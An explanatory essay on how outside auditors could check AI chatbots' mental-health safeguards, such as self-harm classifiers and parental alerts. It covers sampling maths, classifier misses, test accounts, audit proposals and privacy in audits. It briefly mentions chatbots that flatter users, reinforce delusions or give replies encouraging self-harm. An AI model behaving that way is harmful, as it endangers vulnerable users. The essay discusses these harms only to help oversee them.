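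Small settings can affect how well a safeguard protects users. In the therapy chatbot Ash, replies are monitored more closely for at most five turns after a suicide risk is confirmed, according to Stamatis and colleagues. An auditor could truthfully certify that Ash has this safeguard, but the safeguard would not help a user who got a dangerous reply on the sixth turn.

Auditors can also easily test only the safest version of a product by mistake. A good result for ChatGPT's default model on an adult account is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work in teen mode, or in an older model that a paying user has selected.

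The auditor needs the individual ratings from the company's own tests, as well as the totals. For example, clinicians working with OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm from the October 2025 model than from GPT-4o. Their ratings would give an auditor each model's failure rate and show whether anyone had dropped awkward cases. The auditor should then add new test cases, which the company would have to promise not to keep or use for training.

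Rejected flags deserve as much attention as alerts. Suppose a classifier flags 500 cases in a week, and reviewers reject 400 and send alerts for the other 100. An auditor could reread 100 of the rejected cases. If 10 of those should have led to an alert, about 40 of the 400 should have. Even if all 100 alerts were justified, the company would have missed about 29% of the flagged cases that warranted one. OpenAI could calculate this figure for its parental alerts now.

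A safeguard's effect on users is hard to measure even with full access, because the logs only cover what happens in the app. Auditors can compare users just above and just below the threshold for an alert. If the system sends cases to reviewers at a score of 0.80 or higher, users who score 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, but only the second group can trigger an alert. If more of that group mention a week later that they have talked to a parent or a doctor, the alerts probably helped. The comparison needs many users close to the threshold, though, and it can't show how alerts affect people who score 0.99.

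### Why auditors can't just read a random sample

Take a fairly simple claim, that ChatGPT responded acceptably last March when adults in the United States wrote about suicidal thoughts. The auditor first writes down what counts as a failure, for example a reply that encourages self-harm, or one that gives no crisis referral when clinicians think it should. Then the auditor works out how many messages to examine:

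> *n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected failure rate and *d* is the margin of error. For a 5% failure rate and a margin of one percentage point, *n* is about 1,825. The messages should come from 1,825 different people, so that the cases are independent.

Clinicians could grade 1,825 replies in a few weeks, but finding them would take much longer. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so the auditor would have to read about 3.65 million random messages. At ten seconds each, that is more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person, before any grading starts.

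Auditors therefore have to start from the messages that the company's own classifier flagged. But a sample of only flagged messages leaves out everyone the classifier missed, and those people may well have received worse replies, because banners, routing and alerts often depend on a flag. The table shows how much this could matter in a hypothetical month with 100 million messages, of which 50,000 are relevant.

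| Which classifier flagged the messages | Messages | Relevant ones | Failure rate among relevant ones | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 60,000 | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 |
| Only a second one, run by the auditor | 100,000 | 6,000 | 25% | 1,500 |
| Neither | 99.84 million | 4,000 | 40% | 1,600 |

An auditor who used only the company's flags would report a failure rate of 3%. Adding the second classifier would raise it to 5.9%, still below the true rate of 8.6%. The 3% figure would be badly misleading even if the auditor correctly judged every message they read.

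In this example, the second classifier cuts the auditor's reading from 3.65 million messages to about 18,200. To find 1,000 relevant messages in each of the first two rows, the auditor would read about 1,500 from the first and 16,700 from the second. The combined failure rate, weighted by the size of each group, would have the margin of error the auditor wanted, about one point, but it would not cover the last row.

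### Finding what the classifiers missed

Auditors can look for missed messages by reading some of the unflagged ones, but a small sample offers almost no reassurance. If an auditor read 3,000 messages from the last row and found nothing relevant, up to 0.1% of the messages in that row could still be relevant. That would be about 100,000 messages, twice as many as the relevant ones in the entire example. To bring this upper limit down to 5,000, the auditor would have to read about 60,000 messages and find no relevant ones. One person could read that many in about a month, so this is feasible, but in this example they would probably find two or three relevant messages, and the limit would be higher.

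An auditor could find more of the classifier's misses by oversampling where they are likely, such as among messages that scored just below the threshold or chats from people flagged on another day, and then adjusting the totals for the oversampling. Some companies may already have a list of borderline messages. Ash's classifier, for example, first flags messages broadly, and a slower model then discards those it classifies as false alarms. Checking the discarded messages would be an easy way to look for people the slower model wrongly passed over.

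Even with a second classifier, auditors can underestimate how many relevant messages were missed. Suppose the second classifier finds 42,000 relevant messages, of which the company's classifier caught 36,000 and missed 6,000. The company's classifier caught 40,000 in all. A standard method for estimating a total from two overlapping searches, which biologists use to count fish, gives 40,000 × 42,000 / 36,000, or about 46,700 messages. The two classifiers found 46,000 between them, so the estimate implies that they missed only about 700, when in the example they missed 4,000. The method is reliable only if the classifiers make their mistakes independently, but both will tend to miss slang, hints and private jokes. A second classifier from another company, trained on different data, would help somewhat.

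Test accounts avoid this problem because the auditor knows which messages are dangerous. With access to the logs, the auditor could follow each planted message through the classifier, the reviewer and the delivery of the alert. With that access, an auditor could have found out in an afternoon why the Youth AI Safety Institute's new accounts produced no alerts. Someone senior at the company should know which accounts are planted, so that nobody sends the police to an invented emergency, but other staff shouldn't. Test accounts still cover only the messages that a tester thought to write.

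Users could also donate chats from times when they were suicidal, including chats the company's classifier missed. If 200 people donated such conversations and the company's records showed that the classifier had flagged 150, its detection rate for people like them would be 75%, give or take six points. The rate could differ for other users, because donors are people who survived, kept their chats and were willing to share them, and some may donate because they are angry with the company. The estimate would be most useful for checking the company's own figure. If the company claimed to detect 98%, a result of 75% would cast serious doubt on that claim.

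None of these methods is good enough alone, but they fail in different ways. If planted messages, donated chats and the second classifier all gave a detection rate near 80%, the company would find it hard to blame that rate on the method.

### How the proposals compare

Several proposals would give outsiders more access or protect those who test without it. They differ most in who gets to publish the results.

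| Proposal | Access | Publication | Who pays | Who chooses the auditor | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection for good-faith testers | The same as any customer | Testers publish, after disclosing problems responsibly | The testers | Nobody; testers choose themselves | Recommended in January 2026 |
| Attorneys general's letter | Models before release | Auditors publish without the company's approval | No binding rule | No binding rule | A request from December 2025 |
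| AVERI's second level of audit | Internal documents, incident records, staff and systems | The company publishes a summary that the auditor confirms is fair | Usually the company, for now | Usually the company, for now | Voluntary; proposed in January 2026 |
| Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act | Relevant data and premises | The company publishes the report, without confidential details | The company | The company, within independence rules | Law, for services the European Commission designates |
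| Researcher access under the same act | Data for an approved project | Researchers publish | The researchers | A national regulator vets them | Law, with detailed rules since October 2025 |
| White House Accord | Enough to assess the company's controls | Reports go to a committee of the board | The company | The company | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |

The dates are those of the documents themselves, and a request or draft law may have moved on since.

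Legal protection for testers would require almost nothing from companies, though it would not open any new records. Terms of service written to stop misuse can also deter honest researchers, who may lose their accounts or be sued. Brundage and colleagues recommend a "safe harbor" against both risks for people who follow published rules, report problems responsibly and don't misuse private information. Testers might have to show afterwards that they had met these conditions. Legislators could write this protection into law, but companies could provide much of it now by publishing their permission and a promise not to retaliate, as many software companies already do for people who find security flaws. For mental-health safeguards, the permission should explicitly cover simulated users in distress, since those conversations might otherwise look like abuse of the service.

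Auditors with inside access may need legal protection too. A small firm could be sued if its unfavourable report lowered the company's share price, so it might refuse the riskiest audits. But Brundage and colleagues want the protection to be narrow, because if the law shielded both the auditor and the company, an injured user might have nobody to sue.

In December 2025, a large bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. The letter asked the companies to let academic and civil-society groups examine models before release and publish their findings without company approval. The right to publish is the best part of the request. However, the letter is not binding, and testing before release would not show whether the alerts work afterwards.

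An early draft of California's SB 243 would have required regular outside audits of companion chatbots, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had been preparing rival ballot measures in the state, proposed a joint one that included independent child-safety audits. If auditors under such a law report only to the state, parents won't learn whether an alert works. A short public report with the failure rates would fix this.

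AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, founded the non-profit. The Decoder reports that it has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the institute isn't exactly trying to be the auditor, though it plans some pilot audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

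| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could show about a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | How the system behaves with its classifiers on and off, but mostly on the company's word that users get the same system |
| 2 | Several months; $1 million or more | Whether staff follow the written policy, and whether the company picked out its best test results |
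| 3 | Several years; millions of dollars a year | Most concealment, and changes that make an earlier finding out of date |
| 4 | Continuous; millions of dollars a year | Deliberate and well-hidden deception |

The two higher levels were not yet technically feasible when the paper came out. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 is the lowest level that would be much use for checking the parental alert, because the main question is whether the system does what the company promises on its help page. The paper's list of typical level 2 access includes incident records and staff interviews but not a sample of users' conversations. The auditor would have to negotiate for that sample, and could not estimate how often the alert fails in real use without it.

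The EU's Digital Services Act already requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess risks including serious harm to people's mental well-being. The act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study such risks, though a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September 2025, well over the threshold. But the duties begin only after the European Commission designates a service. If it designated ChatGPT only as a search engine, OpenAI could argue that the duties don't cover conversations about suicide because they aren't searches.

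### Will the White House auditors look at harm to users?

Six companies have promised to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

Nothing in the published commitments requires these auditors to check mental-health safeguards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies should have under the accord: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that receives the reports. The controls are for monitoring models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats. Companies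 should also stop their models from breaking into computer systems. Mascellino's account doesn't mention harm to a chatbot's users.

A company could still include mental-health harms, since the named risks are examples and a chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager is badly aligned by any ordinary meaning of the word. But the auditor's job is to assess the controls the company has set up under the accord. If those controls cover only hacking and weapons, an auditor could approve all of them without reading any conversations about self-harm.

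The auditors may also start work before there is a standard to audit against. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The promises are also voluntary, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the arrangement as self-regulation.

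Companion-chatbot companies such as Character.AI did not sign, so even a generous reading of the accord wouldn't reach them.

State laws on the most advanced models may not fill the gap either. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, welcomes three states' preparations for auditing such models. But Brundage and colleagues compared their own four categories of risk with two of the main state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The laws entirely omitted only one category, "emergent social phenomena", which includes self-harm, emotional dependence and AI-related psychosis. Companies' own safety policies partly covered it.

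Journalists could settle much of this in January by asking each company what it hired its auditor to examine. A company that wants credit for the audit should be willing to publish its scope, which contains no trade secrets. If the audit didn't cover self-harm, the company can't fairly cite it as evidence that its mental-health safeguards work.

### Letting auditors read private conversations

The most serious objection to these audits is that strangers would read what people wrote when they were most distressed. Those people didn't write for an auditor, and some might stop confiding in a chatbot, or in anyone, if they thought an auditor was reading. An audit can reduce the intrusion, but each way of doing so has a drawback for the auditor.

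Companies can remove names, addresses and other identifying details, as OpenAI had to do with the chat logs it produced in the copyright litigation. This works fairly well for single messages but poorly for long conversations. A nurse who mentions her small town, her twin sister and a car crash last winter has identified herself to anyone who lives nearby. Removing those details would protect her, but it might also remove what an auditor needs to understand why she was in danger.

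The auditors could instead read the chats in a secure room. Brundage and colleagues suggest having them work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, much as a business lets a potential buyer study confidential files before a takeover. The auditors can't take copies home, and anyone who leaks can face a lawsuit or lose their professional standing. They still see everything in the chats, though, and may recognise someone they know. The company also controls the room, and if it can watch which conversations the auditors open, it may learn what they suspect. The arrangement therefore needs to prevent the company from observing their work. Because the transcripts never leave the room, other researchers can't check the auditors' judgement later, but a second team could independently grade some of the same chats before access ends.

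Auditors can answer many questions without reading any individual records. They could send the company a query, such as how many parental alerts took more than an hour in March, and get back only a number. But even totals can reveal something about a person. If 41 teenagers in a county triggered an alert, and the count drops to 40 when the query leaves out one village, anyone who knows the village's only teenager learns that she triggered one. The system can refuse queries about small groups or add a little random noise to each answer. Changing an answer by about ten hardly matters when the total is 46,000, but it would make a count of 12 failed alerts useless.

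Totals also reflect the classifier's mistakes. A query can count the messages that the company labelled as suicidal, but someone has to read some of them to check whether the labels were right.

Newer techniques may further reduce how much auditors need to read. Brundage and colleagues mention using AI to summarise material too sensitive to share directly. That seems risky here, because a model that misses a veiled reference to suicide when it talks to a user may also leave it out of the summary. They also report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a way to hide the model from the auditor and the auditor's questions from the company, though so far only on small systems that aren't in public use. Cryptography might one day let a company prove, without revealing an alert threshold, that it didn't change the threshold in March, though it couldn't prove that the threshold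 was sensible.

A reasonable audit would combine these methods, using totals wherever a count is enough and having a few clinicians read a sample of perhaps 2,000 conversations in a secure room, with names removed. The clinicians would take only the rates out of the room. Users should be told about such audits and either allowed to opt out or asked to opt in, as Ash's users were, although people who take part may differ from those who don't.

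### Secrets, costs and who hires the auditor

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret. If OpenAI published its self-harm thresholds and the phrases that trigger them, people could more easily word their messages to avoid detection. But the public can understand a finding that the system missed 20% of at-risk users without knowing the thresholds. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, while the public gets the scope, the level of assurance and the conclusions. If a company withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about them and say so in the report. Otherwise the company could get a better result by refusing than by cooperating.

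A cost of $1 million comes to less than a dollar for each of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's suicide estimate. It would be an obstacle for a small company with one companion chatbot, so a regulator could ask such a company for less, perhaps an inexpensive automated test like VERA-MH and a check of a few hundred real conversations.

Keeping auditors independent of the companies that pay them is harder. A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps, but the auditor still hopes for next year's contract. Rules in other fields treat an auditor's independence as doubtful once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. Because there are so few large AI companies, a firm that specializes in auditing them could pass that threshold with its first client. There are also few experts, and many own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors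 from holding such shares and require a waiting period before people move between a company and its auditor. They also cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor must sign the findings personally.

They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit. That is also when each company is due to hire its own auditor under the White House Accord. One alternative would be for the companies to pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to hire auditors and assign them to companies. An auditor could then criticize a company without losing income.

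People in the auditing business see the same weakness. In *Schellman CEO*, an article about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor calls for rules so that cheap, careless firms can't undercut careful ones. Both work for firms that could gain from stricter rules, which would shut out some competitors, but the argument is sound. In the United States, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish bad work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI that could repeat an audit to see whether it gets the same result.

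An honest auditor can still approve a safeguard that doesn't work if the audit checks only documents. A company could produce a written policy on parental alerts, training records for its reviewers and minutes of the meeting that approved the feature, all in order, even if no alert had reached a parent. To prevent this, auditors should have to report at least one measured failure rate for each safeguard they audit, with the number of cases behind it, how they found those cases and which groups of users the rate leaves out. They should set the method in advance and let the company correct factual errors but not rewrite the conclusions.

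The auditor should also state when the report stops being valid. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and again that November, so a two-month audit begun in September would have been out of date by the time it was published. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that lapse, or drop to a lower level, when something important changes. For the parental alert, such a change could be a new model, a different threshold or fewer reviewers. The company would have to tell the auditor about each change, and the auditor could send a new batch of planted messages the same week.
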